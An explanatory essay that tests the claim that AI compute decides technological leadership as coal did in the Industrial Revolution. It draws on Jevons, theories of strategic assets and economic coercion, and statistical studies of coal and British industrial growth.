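# Is compute to AI what coal was to industrialization? Testing the claim that one physical input decides technological leadership

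## What the comparison of compute with coal claims

Compute is the processing power needed to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers. Many officials and analysts believe that whoever controls compute will lead in AI. They often compare compute to coal in the Industrial Revolution, when Britain mined and burned more coal than any other country and became the first industrial power. Governments already act on this belief. Several pay for data centers at home, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

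### What coal did and what compute does

Coal first changed industry as a source of heat. In 1709 Abraham Darby, an ironmaster at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, worked out how to smelt iron ore with coke, a purified coal that burns hotter and cleaner, instead of charcoal. According to the Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research to the public, Britain's iron output grew from about 2,500 tonnes a year in the early eighteenth century to 180,000 in 1800 and 2.5 million in 1850. Charcoal could not have supported the 1850 output, because even with half the country under woodland for the iron trade, output would have reached at most 1.25 million tonnes.

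Coal began to provide motion later, through the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines, which flooding had until then kept shallower than 50 metres. The first engines burned coal themselves and let miners reach more of it. Steam spread slowly to other industries, but by 1870 it supplied 90% of the horsepower in British industry. Economic historians still disagree about how much of Britain's growth to credit to coal, though the iron figures leave little doubt that an iron industry of that size needed coal.

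Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI: data, compute, and algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working system. AI companies use compute at several stages. During development, they use the most in training, when a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, processes vast amounts of data and the training algorithm changes the values until the program performs well. The result is a model. Engineers measure the compute used in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or work from it, takes far less compute per copy, but a company with many customers runs many copies. Researchers also use compute for experiments to find out which methods deserve a large training run.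 The modern period began around 2010 to 2012, when researchers started to train networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to draw images on screens, which let them make the networks much larger.

### Jevons and the price of coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's leadership among nations depended on its coal. He called coal the "mainspring of modern material civilization" because nothing else could supply enough iron and steam, and he asked how long Britain could stay ahead.

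Around 1860 Britain mined about 80 million of the world's 130 million tons of coal a year, but its coalfields covered some 5,400 square miles, compared with more than 196,000 in the United States. Jevons expected British mines to get deeper and their coal to cost more, rather than to run out. He calculated that if consumption kept multiplying at the same rate for a little over a century, the average mine would be 4,000 feet deep. Coal at Pittsburgh already sold at the pit for two to four shillings, while English coal cost six to ten. He expected the industries that depended on cheap fuel to move to Pennsylvania eventually, starting with crude iron.

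Jevons considered several ways around Britain's dependence on its own coal and rejected them. He saw no substitute for coal, and he thought importing it made no commercial sense. British ships took coal out and brought bulky food and raw materials home, so if Britain had to import its fuel as well, its outgoing ships would have little to carry. His critics placed more hope in engines that burned less coal. Jevons answered that greater efficiency makes coal more profitable to use, so people use more of it, an effect economists now call the Jevons paradox. In the preface to his second edition, he added that "other nations can use improved engines as well as ourselves". If every country makes the same saving, the one with the cheapest fuel stays ahead.

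Jevons himself limited the argument. He predicted an end to Britain's growth and supremacy, but not its ruin. He also knew that the United States had the best coal in the world and was not yet the leading manufacturer, because Americans were short of capital and labor and had so much good land that both went to farming first. On his account, coal decided which country led only among countries that already had the other things manufacturing needed. The physicist John Tyndall, whose letter Jevons printed in the preface, went further and thought that a people with several times the energy and intellect of a coal-rich rival might still fail to compete. A coal-rich country that stays behind is consistent with Jevons's argument, but a coal-poor country that gets ahead by skill would be serious evidence against Tyndall's.

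Jevons also doubted that Britain could easily keep its coal to itself. Exports had reached about nine million tons in 1865, and he quoted a French official report according to which the simple way to compete with English manufacturers was to buy English coal. This worried him, but he still argued against an export ban, which he reckoned would cost the country as much as the income tax at its worst. He thought even an export duty would look like bad faith from a nation that had just urged free trade on everyone else.

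### Oil, steel and uranium

Writers today compare compute to oil and steel more often than to coal. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an agreement among friendly governments to secure the supply chains of AI. According to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the under secretary in charge, contrasted the century of oil and steel with a new one that "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Uri Gabai, an analyst writing for the geopolitical service GIS, read this as a statement that the foundation of world power had moved. Helberg claimed less for compute in a speech of January 2026, transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), where he described three contests that the United States has to win, over innovation, market share and secure supply. In his account, chip shortages would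 slow the country down, but a good supply of chips would not win the other two contests.

Other versions of the claim are bolder. The oil historian Daniel Yergin wrote that "oil has meant mastery", and a commentary in Fortune (2024) applies the line to semiconductors. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the countries that host today's data centers will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it.

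Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the fullest case for comparing compute with oil and steel in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. He argues that compute shares four properties with them: it is scarce, a few holders have most of it, governments can control it, and it has great economic and military value. His historical example is the Second World War, in which oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, over Japan. He also considers the objection that better algorithms will make compute matter less. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. Grunewald replies much as Jevons did: when algorithms improve, developers train larger models and serve more users, so total spending on compute rises.

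Grunewald also answers John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to innovate. If having less compute were an advantage, Grunewald says, countries would put tariffs on AI chips, companies would sell off the ones they own, and universities, which have few, would produce a growing share of new algorithms. This refutes the idea that scarcity helps on balance, but it does not address Villasenor's forecast that China would one day make its own advanced chips and then have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

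Some policy writers also compare chips to oil to argue for market rules and international bodies that would keep chip supplies stable. Private companies produce and trade oil, governments depend on it, and over a century they have built up such arrangements for it. These writers find oil a better guide than nuclear weapons, and their argument does not depend on oil giving its owners an advantage.

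Others, who want to limit dangerous AI as states have limited nuclear weapons, compare compute with uranium instead. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the two production chains. Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn materials into chips, which data centers use to train models of lesser or greater capability. Both chains are slow, expensive and open to inspection. The chip supply is in one respect easier to monitor, because some steps in making chips have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59.

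The same appendix lists where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them as they detect nuclear material. Enriched uranium has fairly few uses, while a capable model has very many. The worst difference is that once a developer releases a model's weights (the values fixed by training), a person with moderate skill can run the model without the compute used to train it, whereas a published bomb design has often not been enough to get anyone a bomb. Sastry and colleagues are still encouraged by the nuclear record, because states have controlled a much-desired technology across the world with few failures, of which they name only North Korea.

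### Three claims in one

The comparison of compute with coal can support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence, and much of the disagreement about compute comes from confusing them. Necessity is the claim that leaders need the input. Deniability is the claim that someone can withhold it from rivals. Decisiveness is the claim that having the input determines who leads, which is what most people have in mind when they speak of coal and Britain.

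| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Nobody reaches the front without a great deal of the input, and more of the other inputs cannot make up for a shortage | A country or company leads with little of it, through better methods or a substitute |
| Deniability | Suppliers are few, replacements take years, and rivals fall short after a cutoff | Rivals smuggle, rent, stockpile or make the input, or obtain what others have made with it |
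| Decisiveness | A country that gains the input by luck or accident then moves ahead | Countries rich in it lag behind, or countries with similar amounts end up far apart |

One claim can be true of an input while another is false. British coal in 1865 was necessary, at least for making iron on a large scale, but it was hard to deny to rivals, since any port in Europe could buy it. The uranium analogy concerns only the first two claims and doesn't imply that the country with the most uranium will lead the world. Sastry and colleagues write that "compute alone does not determine AI capabilities" and note that some specialized systems do impressive things with far less compute.

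Decisiveness is the hardest of the three to test, because rich countries and successful companies can afford the most chips, so a large stock of compute may be a result of leading as well as a cause. This is why the test in the table requires gains by luck or accident, such as having a coalfield, rather than by purchase. Grunewald's evidence consists largely of company spending and the steady relation, over more than ten years, between the compute used in training and a model's test scores. This is good evidence that compute is necessary, but it cannot show which of several companies, all spending heavily, will come out ahead. One reader of his essay on Peter Wildeford's newsletter thought the spending figures were circular, because high company valuations justify buying compute, the buying makes compute look strategic, and looking strategic justifies the valuations.

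DeepSeek's result shows that a follower could spend much less money to reach a level the leader had reached the year before. The claim that compute is necessary is about leaders, so the result doesn't settle whether anyone can get there first on a small budget.

### A fuel and a machine

Coal and chips also differ in kind. Miners have to dig coal where deposits exist, and a furnace burns it once. Factories make chips, which work for years on one task after another and lose value mainly because better chips appear. Another reader of the Grunewald essay objected to the comparison with oil because compute is "not discovered, but made", and the objection applies equally to coal. Sastry and colleagues correct their own uranium analogy in the same way, comparing a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant. Elsewhere in the paper they call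 compute an engine whose fuel is data.

A chip resembles a steam engine, and the electricity that runs it is the closest equivalent to coal. Like coal, electricity is used up when a machine runs, and a data center stops without it. Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025).

The difference alters each part of the claim. An engine stops once its coal stockpile runs out, but a rival denied new chips can keep using the ones it owns, so the denial works slowly, as those chips age and the other side buys better ones. A lead in compute also needs constant renewal, while a good coal seam could sustain a lead for a generation. Chip owners also risk having better technology leave their equipment unused, a loss that coal owners seldom faced. A reader of the same newsletter recalled the optical cable that companies laid in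 the late 1990s, much of which stood unused when new equipment let each fiber carry far more data.

Costs support the same conclusion. Jevons explained that where coal was cheap, a simple engine that wasted it was more profitable for a manufacturer than an elaborate one that saved it. Cheap coal could therefore draw whole industries to the places that had it. In AI, the equipment costs more than the energy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its life and found that doubling electricity prices would reduce that value by $441 million, or between 4 and 5 percent. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of building a data center. They sell at similar prices everywhere, and no country has a natural supply of them comparable to the Pittsburgh coal seam.

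A few countries can make the machines that AI runs on, which almost reverses the situation Jevons described in 1865. He assumed that good engine designs would spread to any capable people, while cheap coal would stay where it was. In AI, the methods spread quickly and anyone can download some of the finished models, but a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment that produces them, and most of their rivals cannot afford to catch up.

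## Theory: when control of one input gives power

A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips. How much power this gives anyone over others depends on how much those others need the chips, how well they could manage without them, and how soon they could make their own. Political scientists have tried to identify which goods a government should worry about losing, and economists have tried to estimate how much a loss would cost.

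### Ding and Dafoe's formula

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for how far a good or technology deserves the attention of a country's leaders:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is what the asset contributes to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Here, it leads companies or single branches of the armed forces to do too little about the asset unless the state steps in. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality helps or harms one country and not its rivals; the term does not refer here to state ownership.

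Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors because an asset that lacks any one of them is not strategic, however much it has of the others. Infantry need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so ordinary army purchasing is enough. A new brewing technique might be very hard for latecomers to master, but beer matters little to national power. Basic medical research is important and companies do too little of it, but its results soon benefit rivals too.

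The externality can take three forms, which Ding and Dafoe call logics. Under the cumulative logic, an early lead or large scale keeps competitors out, as with jet engines, where Chinese firms still trailed the top producers despite state support. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset benefits the whole economy in ways its builders cannot charge for, as American railroads did between 1850 and 1890. The dependency logic covers goods with few suppliers and few substitutes. A company that imports such a good considers its own risk but not the harm a cutoff would do to the rest of the country. The supply of such a good has a chokepoint, a stage with so few providers that whoever controls it can cut others off.

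The dependency logic comes close to the deniability that the coal comparison requires. The cumulative logic comes closest to decisiveness, since a country that gets ahead in such an industry finds it easier to stay ahead. But the formula measures how much attention an asset deserves, and a country could hold a very strategic asset and still fall behind. Ding and Dafoe applied their framework to American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, and they concede that the case cannot prove that governments gain wealth and power by choosing the right assets, because too many other things affect both.

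### Coal in 1800, coal in 1914 and chips now

Coal was already important in 1800, though mostly as a source of heat. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that British coal output that year gave as much energy as 15 million acres of woodland, about a quarter of the area of Britain (repeated in Fernihough and O'Rourke, *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, 2014). Steam engines still mattered little, and estimates of what they saved the economy are tiny. By 1914 coal powered most of industry, but oil had begun to replace it at sea. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, had to decide whether to switch British warships to oil, which made them faster and let them sail further. AI chips are important for building frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, and they grow more important as AI does.

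Coal's externality in 1800 was mainly of the infrastructure kind. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British inventors designed machines that used cheap coal and capital to save expensive labor, and that the gains went to many industries besides mining. The cumulative logic hardly applied to the coal itself. Ding and Dafoe say that one country's investment in uranium ore did not make the ore harder for others to obtain, and the same is true of coal seams. There was also little dependency in 1800, because Britain dug its own coal and few foreign industries yet ran on it. By 1914 countries without mines did depend on imports, while Britain, Germany and the United States had large coalfields of their own. Britain's new dependency was on oil, which it had to import from distant countries.

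Chips have all three kinds of externality. Only a few firms can pay for the factories and build up the experience to run them, advances in chips improve computers, machine tools and robots, and a small group of manufacturers supplies both armies and industry. Cumulative advantages usually fade when a technology matures and its design becomes standard, as happened with steel. Ding and Dafoe count chips as an exception, because for decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years and latecomers had to catch up with a technology that kept improving.

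Nationalization was high for coal in 1800. Coal is heavy and none of its weight ends up in the finished product, so before the railways it was cheaper to put a factory near the mine. Cheaper transport reduced this advantage in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century, and in 1914 importers could share the benefits of coal as long as trade stayed open. For chips, nationalization differs between externalities, so a single number can't capture it. Cutting off a country's supply harms that country and may benefit the one that imposes the cutoff. The benefits of AI spread more widely, because companies abroad can rent the models or download some of them.

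Ding and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI and that dependency was getting too much attention. They also pointed out that the logics can conflict. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment. Export controls, which require a government license for sales abroad, would use China's dependence on that equipment, but they would also give sales and experience to European and Japanese competitors.

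### What a dearer input costs

Most countries without coal could still buy it at a higher price. When the price of an input rises a little, total cost rises by about the input's cost share (the fraction of total cost spent on it) times the percentage price rise. If a factory spends 5% of its costs on fuel and fuel becomes 10% more expensive, its total costs rise by about 0.5%. This assumes the factory uses as much fuel as before. If it can save fuel or switch to another kind, its costs rise by less, so the rule gives an upper limit for a price rise of any size.

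The economic historian Joel Mokyr used this kind of reasoning to argue that a lack of coal does not explain why Ireland failed to industrialize before the famine of the 1840s. As Fernihough and O'Rourke report his figures, Ireland imported coal from Britain and paid 100 to 150% more for it, but fuel was at most 4% of costs outside metallurgy. Coal at double the price would therefore have added at most 4% to an Irish manufacturer's costs, and coal at two and a half times the price at most 6%. Mokyr put the upper limit at 10% and thought that lower Irish wages should have more than made up for the extra cost. If wages were 30% of costs, for example, wages a fifth below the British level would have cancelled a 6% rise.

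The calculation leaves out iron, for which Mokyr accepts that being near coal mattered more. Balderston, another historian, has questioned what a small cost share means. Between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, so coal was a small share of its costs because it was cheap, not because the industry used little. This does not change the Irish result, because the calculation already includes the higher Irish price. But it matters for a country that would have to pay many times as much for coal. At twenty times the old price, an input that had made up 4% of a factory's costs would add 76% to them if the factory could not use less of it.

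Gregory Clark and David Jacks estimated what it would have cost Britain to import Baltic timber with the same energy content as its coal if Europe had had no coal at all. The cost would have been no more than 4% of national income as late as the 1860s, though by then the Baltic forests would have come under strain. That strain matters because an estimate based on prices holds only while somebody will sell the quantity needed at that price.

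### When the input runs short

A country under embargo faces a limit on quantity, and the cost-share rule can then go badly wrong. To see why, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. In the most common one for this purpose, the elasticity of substitution is constant. This number, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another: it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. For two equally weighted inputs, A and B, the function is

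output = [½ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Start with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output, and cut A to a tenth while B stays the same.

If σ is 0.5, the inputs are poor substitutes. The inner exponent, (σ−1)/σ, is −1, so raising each amount to that power gives its reciprocal, which is 10 for A and 1 for B. The average of 10 and 1 is 5.5. The outer exponent is also −1, so output is 1 divided by 5.5, or 18% of its old level. The scarce input dominates the average because the reciprocal of a small amount is large.

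If σ is 2, the inputs replace each other fairly well. The inner exponent is ½, so the formula takes the square root of each input, giving 0.32 for A and 1 for B. Their average is 0.66, which the outer exponent of 2 squares to 0.43, so output falls to 43%. At σ = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as σ gets closer to 1 it approaches the square root of A times the square root of B, which is 0.32 × 1, or 32%.

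The table shows output after cuts of several sizes, as a share of its original level. In the last column, A accounts for only 4% of costs, as fuel did in Mokyr's industries.

| Elasticity of substitution | A cut by 10% | A cut to a tenth | A cut off entirely | A cut to a tenth, cost share 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 18% | 0% | 74% |
| 1 | 95% | 32% | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | 95% | 43% | 25% | 95% |

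For a cut of 10%, the elasticity makes almost no difference. Output falls by about 5% in every row, which is A's starting cost share of one half multiplied by the cut. The same rule gives a loss of 45% for a cut of 90%, but the true loss is larger in every row and is 82% with poor substitutes. A small cost share also gives less protection than the rule implies. If a factory spends 4% of its costs on an input and loses nine-tenths of it, the rule gives a 3.6% loss of output. At an elasticity of 0.5, the loss is 26%, about seven times as much.

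So Mokyr's reasoning could be right for Ireland but wrong for an embargo. Irish manufacturers could buy as much coal as they wanted, at a higher price. A country under a chip embargo has to produce with fewer chips, and its losses depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution between chips and other inputs. For AI, the elasticity that matters is between compute and researchers' work, and estimates of it fall on both sides of 1.

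Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. An ironmaster who lost his coal could do little within a week, but over decades ironmasters could develop different furnaces and customers could buy less iron. Mokyr believed that without coal, inventors would have put their ingenuity into replacing it instead of using it, most obviously with water power, peat and wood. In terms of the formula, he thought the long-run elasticity was high.

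### Threats to cut off supply

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, use the same production function to study coercion. One country threatens to stop selling certain goods unless another does what it wants. The target will obey only if obeying costs it less than losing the goods, so the most that the first country can demand equals the loss that the cutoff would cause. For elasticities above 1 that loss is

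loss = β × 1/(σ−1) × log(1/(1−Ω))

Here Ω (omega) is the share of the target's spending that goes to the threatened goods, and the loss is in logarithms. β measures returns to scale. When it is below 1, doubling all inputs less than doubles output. If β is 1, the elasticity σ is 2 and Ω is one half, the loss is log 2, which means that output halves. In the table, a complete cutoff at the same elasticity left only 25% of output. More is left here because the target spends the money it has saved on the other input and gets twice as much of it. At an elasticity of 1 or less, the extra input does not help, and losing any one input stops production.

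In the formula, as expected, a threat is stronger when the goods are harder to replace and when the target spends more on them. Less obviously, power rises very steeply as control of an input approaches 100%, a point that *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) emphasises. Suppose a country buys one kind of input from several sources, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 between them. If it loses sources that took 95% of its spending, the same money buys a twentieth as much of the input. If it loses sources that took 85%, the money buys three-twentieths as much, which is three times the amount in the first case. An alternative supplier with a modest share can therefore remove much of a dominant supplier's power.

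Clayton and colleagues name three conditions for American chip restrictions to be powerful: the United States must control a large share of the technology worldwide, other chips must be clearly inferior, and chips must make a large difference to the productivity of the firms cut off. They apply the same reasoning to the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Withholding them from China is a strong threat only as long as China can neither buy nor build a close substitute. Evasion weakens a threat proportionally, so if the target expects to get the goods half the time anyway, for example through a third country, the threat is half as strong.

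A dominant country can also combine threats. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, give the example of a country that threatens to cut off both semiconductors and access to the dollar-based financial system, so that a target that defies it on one matter loses both. They call an input strategic when many sectors use it, when it adds a lot of value for them and when substitutes are poor. Oil, gas and rare earths have these properties for physical reasons. Other goods acquire them because production gets cheaper with scale and the largest supplier drives out the rest. Advanced chips are strategic mostly because of scale and experience, and a country could in principle build such a position by investing, whereas it could not create a coal deposit.

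Coercion and denial are different uses of a chokepoint, although governments often mix them. A government that wants concessions does best if it never has to carry out its threat. A government that wants to slow a rival has to stop the sales, giving up the revenue and any concessions it might have won by threatening to. The formula measures the damage in both cases, but damaging a rival does not put a country in the lead.

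### Networks and their hubs

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how some countries gain such positions without planning to. Companies look for efficiency, and in many industries the efficient arrangement sends most of the traffic through a few hubs. New users join the hub that already has the most users, which makes it even more useful. A government with authority over the hub can then use it against others. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

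Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. Under the panopticon effect it collects information that passes through the hub, and under the chokepoint effect it cuts others off. For either, the state must have legal or physical control of the hub, as well as laws and agencies at home that let it give orders to the companies concerned. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, has its headquarters near Brussels and served about 11,000 institutions in 2016. But the European Union could not use it as a weapon unless all member states agreed, because it had no counterpart to the American office that enforces sanctions. The United States collected vast amounts of information from the internet companies on its soil but had no institutions that could order them to shut other countries out.

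Farrell and Newman say that the theory does not cover every traded good. The oil market has too many buyers and sellers to offer a single point of control. By the same reasoning, coal offered none either, since ships could load it in many countries. Britain's hubs before the First World War were in communications, finance and insurance. The historian Nicholas Lambert has described British plans to disrupt enemy economies by using a near monopoly of the communications that world trade relied on. Unlike coal, AI chips do offer points of control, because their production passes through a few companies that a few governments can command.

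A buyer in an open market can still depend on one supplier. Ding and Dafoe note that Japan relied on the United States for 80% of its oil before the 1941 embargo. This reliance made Japan vulnerable even though other countries also produced oil.

### Whether targets can replace the input in time

Every use of a chokepoint gives others a reason to find a way around it, as Farrell and Newman acknowledge. In 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, and the ban seems to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Later chip controls gave it more reason to produce chips at home. Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on" when Western governments considered excluding Russia from SWIFT.

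After the sanctions of 2014, Russia built its own payment messaging system and reduced its dependence on Western finance. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American-led coalition's financial power over Russia had fallen by about half by 2021, which helps to explain why the sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many expected. They calculate this from Russian spending patterns and an assumed elasticity, so the figure describes Russia's exposure rather than measured damage. Their theory also suggests that a rival financial system would need only 10% of the world market to do most of the harm to American power that it could ever do.

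But a target may not have enough time to find alternatives. Farrell and Newman argue that networks resist change in the short and medium term, because a user who leaves the hub alone loses contact with everyone who stays. Ding and Dafoe describe a small case from 1988, when the American company Avtex announced that it was closing. Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fiber that the United States needed for missiles and rockets. Engineers could have certified other sources or adapted other fibers, but the remaining stock would have run out first, so the government had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

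Germany found a substitute more quickly in the First World War. The British blockade cut it off from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, an essential ingredient of explosives. German industry made synthetic nitrogen instead, and without it Germany might have lost the war much earlier. The nitrate supply met every test of a chokepoint, since production was concentrated, the use was vital and an enemy navy blocked shipments, but the cutoff still did not decide the war.

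Cutting off a country's chip supply works slowly, because the chips it already has keep running. But learning to make advanced chips also takes years, since much of the skill comes only with practice. The power a chokepoint gives therefore depends on how long the contest lasts. If an early lead in AI lets a country improve its systems faster than anyone can follow, a delay of a few years could decide the contest. Ding and Dafoe expected slower change, because they class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that finds uses in most of the economy, and earlier technologies of this kind took decades and many further inventions to spread. If AI takes thirty years to spread, a chokepoint that lasts five would make little difference.

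## Statistical studies of coal and industrial growth

Because nobody chose where coalfields lie, economists can test whether coal was decisive by comparing places that had it with places that did not. Some credit coal with most of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900. Others calculate that England could have done without its mines at modest cost, or find that English textile mills did not depend on nearby coal at all. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies address different questions: where industry settled, how much the whole economy gained, and what started the process.

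### Where industry settled

In a 2014 working paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke tracked the populations of 2,147 cities from 1300 to 1900. They used city size because regional income figures do not go back that far. They measured the straight-line distance from each city to the nearest of 124 major European coalfields marked in a 1931 atlas. They used this distance as a proxy for the price of coal, and it is a fairly good one. In Britain and Ireland in the 1840s, coal was cheaper in cities closer to a coalfield, with a correlation of −0.74.

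Their method compares cities near coal with cities far from it, before and after industry learned to smelt iron with coke and to run steam engines. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(population) = city effect + year effect + β × ln(proximity to coal) × after + controls + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "after" equals 1 in years later than a chosen date, such as 1750, and 0 in earlier years. The city effect accounts for whatever made a city permanently large, such as being a capital, and the year effect accounts for growth that all European cities shared. β measures how much more the cities near coal grew once the new technology existed. The controls include distance to coasts and rivers, the ruggedness of the land, its suitability for potatoes and grain, and the state each city belonged to in each period.

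Mining companies may have developed some coalfields because large cities nearby offered customers. City growth would then have caused the mining. Fernihough and O'Rourke addressed this problem with an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause and influences the result only through that cause. They used closeness to rock from the Carboniferous period, which often contains coal and formed about 300 million years before any city existed. They predicted each city's closeness to coal from its closeness to this rock, then related city growth to the prediction. A mine that opened only because customers lived nearby does not affect the prediction. The method assumes that the rock helped cities only through coal, but iron ore and fire clay often lie in the same strata, so some of the effect may be due to them.

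Fernihough and O'Rourke find that, with controls, cities near coal were no larger than other cities before 1750 but grew faster afterward. The effect came later outside the United Kingdom, as expected if the technology spread from there. Their estimates were larger with the instrument than without it. They attribute the difference to errors in their measure of distance, which ignores the quality of each coalfield and the ease of shipping by sea. They report the same pattern in the abstract of the version published in 2021, which has a sample of 2,180 cities, according to the Economics Observatory.

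The research on single industries that Fernihough and O'Rourke review is more mixed. In the late nineteenth century, industries that used a lot of steam settled near coal in Britain, as did metalworking and cotton in Germany. But coal prices had little influence on where fuel-intensive American industries settled between 1880 and 1920, and mineral deposits had no influence on industrial location in Poland between the world wars. Cheap transport probably explains part of this. By about 1890, it cost less to carry coke to the iron ore of Lorraine than to carry the ore to the coal of the Ruhr, because furnaces needed much less coke than before. Fernihough and O'Rourke end their study in 1900 because railways and electricity were by then making it less important for industry to be near coal. *Fickle Fossils* (Fritzsche and Wolf, 2025) describes how cheap oil made coal regions' old advantage a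 disadvantage in the 1960s, and how those with more skilled workers adapted better.

### Why textile mills did not follow coal

Coal seems to have mattered much less in textiles, the leading industry of the early Industrial Revolution. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, asked why some English counties industrialized between the 1760s and the 1830s while others declined. They found that counties with low wages and many skilled mechanics industrialized, and that closeness to coal explained little of the difference.

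In a 2020 discussion paper, Kelly and colleagues examined why the share of men working in textiles in 1831 varied across 41 counties. They measured skill before industry took off by counting mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census by county of birth, since most of these men had learned their trade in the 1790s. This measure, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explain about 70% of the variation. A county with 10% more mechanics had a textile share about 20% larger, and a county with farm wages 10% lower had a share nearly twice as large. When Kelly and colleagues added distance to coal, its estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

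Textile mills might have attracted or trained the mechanics, which would reverse cause and effect. Kelly and colleagues tested this with an instrumental variable, the fee a family paid in the mid-eighteenth century to apprentice a son to a watchmaker. They expected lower fees where many masters in the metal trades competed for apprentices. These fees could hardly reflect the later demands of cotton mills, and using them left the result much the same. With only 41 counties, though, the estimates have wide margins of error.

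Coal still mattered to textiles, because it helped to produce the mechanics. Blacksmiths, founders and toolmakers needed cheap heat, and their trades had grown up near coal since at least the sixteenth century. In Lancashire, watchmakers settled around an outcrop of low-sulfur coal that suited brass smelting. When Richard Arkwright built his first spinning frame, a Warrington instrument maker lent him a smith and a watch-tool maker for the heavier parts, and the watchmaker John Kay made the clockwork. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a county twice as far from coal as another had 20 to 25 percent fewer mechanics. Two of their further checks use distance to coal as an instrument for skill, which assumes that coal affected textiles only through skill.

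A regression that controls for skill therefore hides most of coal's effect, just as comparing only fields with equally moist soil would hide the effect of rain on crops. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough idea of the hidden effect. If doubling the distance to coal removes a fifth to a quarter of the mechanics, and textile employment changes twice as fast as the number of mechanics, then a county twice as far from coal would have had a textile share about 40% smaller.

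Gloucestershire dominated English woolen manufacture in the mid-eighteenth century, but by 1851 West Yorkshire had taken over the trade. The historian Jennifer Tann blamed Gloucestershire's decline on the lack of a large coalfield nearby. Without one, Gloucestershire and its neighbors had no heavy iron or engineering industry, and so no skilled metalworkers for mill owners to hire.

Metalworking itself depended directly on coal. In 1851, the share of men who made metal was about a third lower in a county twice as far from a coalfield. But many parts of Britain had coal, and the industry gathered mostly in Staffordshire, Warwickshire and Worcestershire, where people had practiced the same processes for centuries. Kelly and colleagues found, as they had expected, that mechanical skill made no difference in shoemaking, woodworking and other trades that had hardly mechanized.

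The dates and places of the two studies also explain part of the difference. Steam engines supplied about a fifth of industrial horsepower in Britain in 1800 and still less than half in 1830, so the county study mostly covers a time when few textile machines ran on coal. The city study continues to 1900, when nearly all did. Access to coal also varied less within England than across Europe. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, boats could reach some 580 places in England and Wales, and coal in the west of England cost about as much as in industrial Yorkshire. Because all the counties could buy coal, comparing them will understate how much access to it mattered.

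*Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”* (Jonell, Jones and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much power Britain's rivers could supply, using a detailed elevation map, climate records and old surveys of mill sites. It compares the result with a government count of textile factories' power in 1838. No county used more than 14% of its potential water power, and most used less than 2%. Across Britain, rivers could have met most of the factories' power needs, including those already met by steam engines.

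Manchester was the exception. Mills used 26% of the available water power on average in the Mersey basin, and 40% along the River Irwell. On some tributaries, the stream could not have powered all the mills' wheels at once. Hydropower engineers reckon that costs rise steeply at these levels, as users compete for the same water. Early mill owners often bought a steam engine to keep the wheel turning in dry weather by pumping water back above it. Historians have traced 64 such engines to British cotton mills, 24 of them near Manchester.

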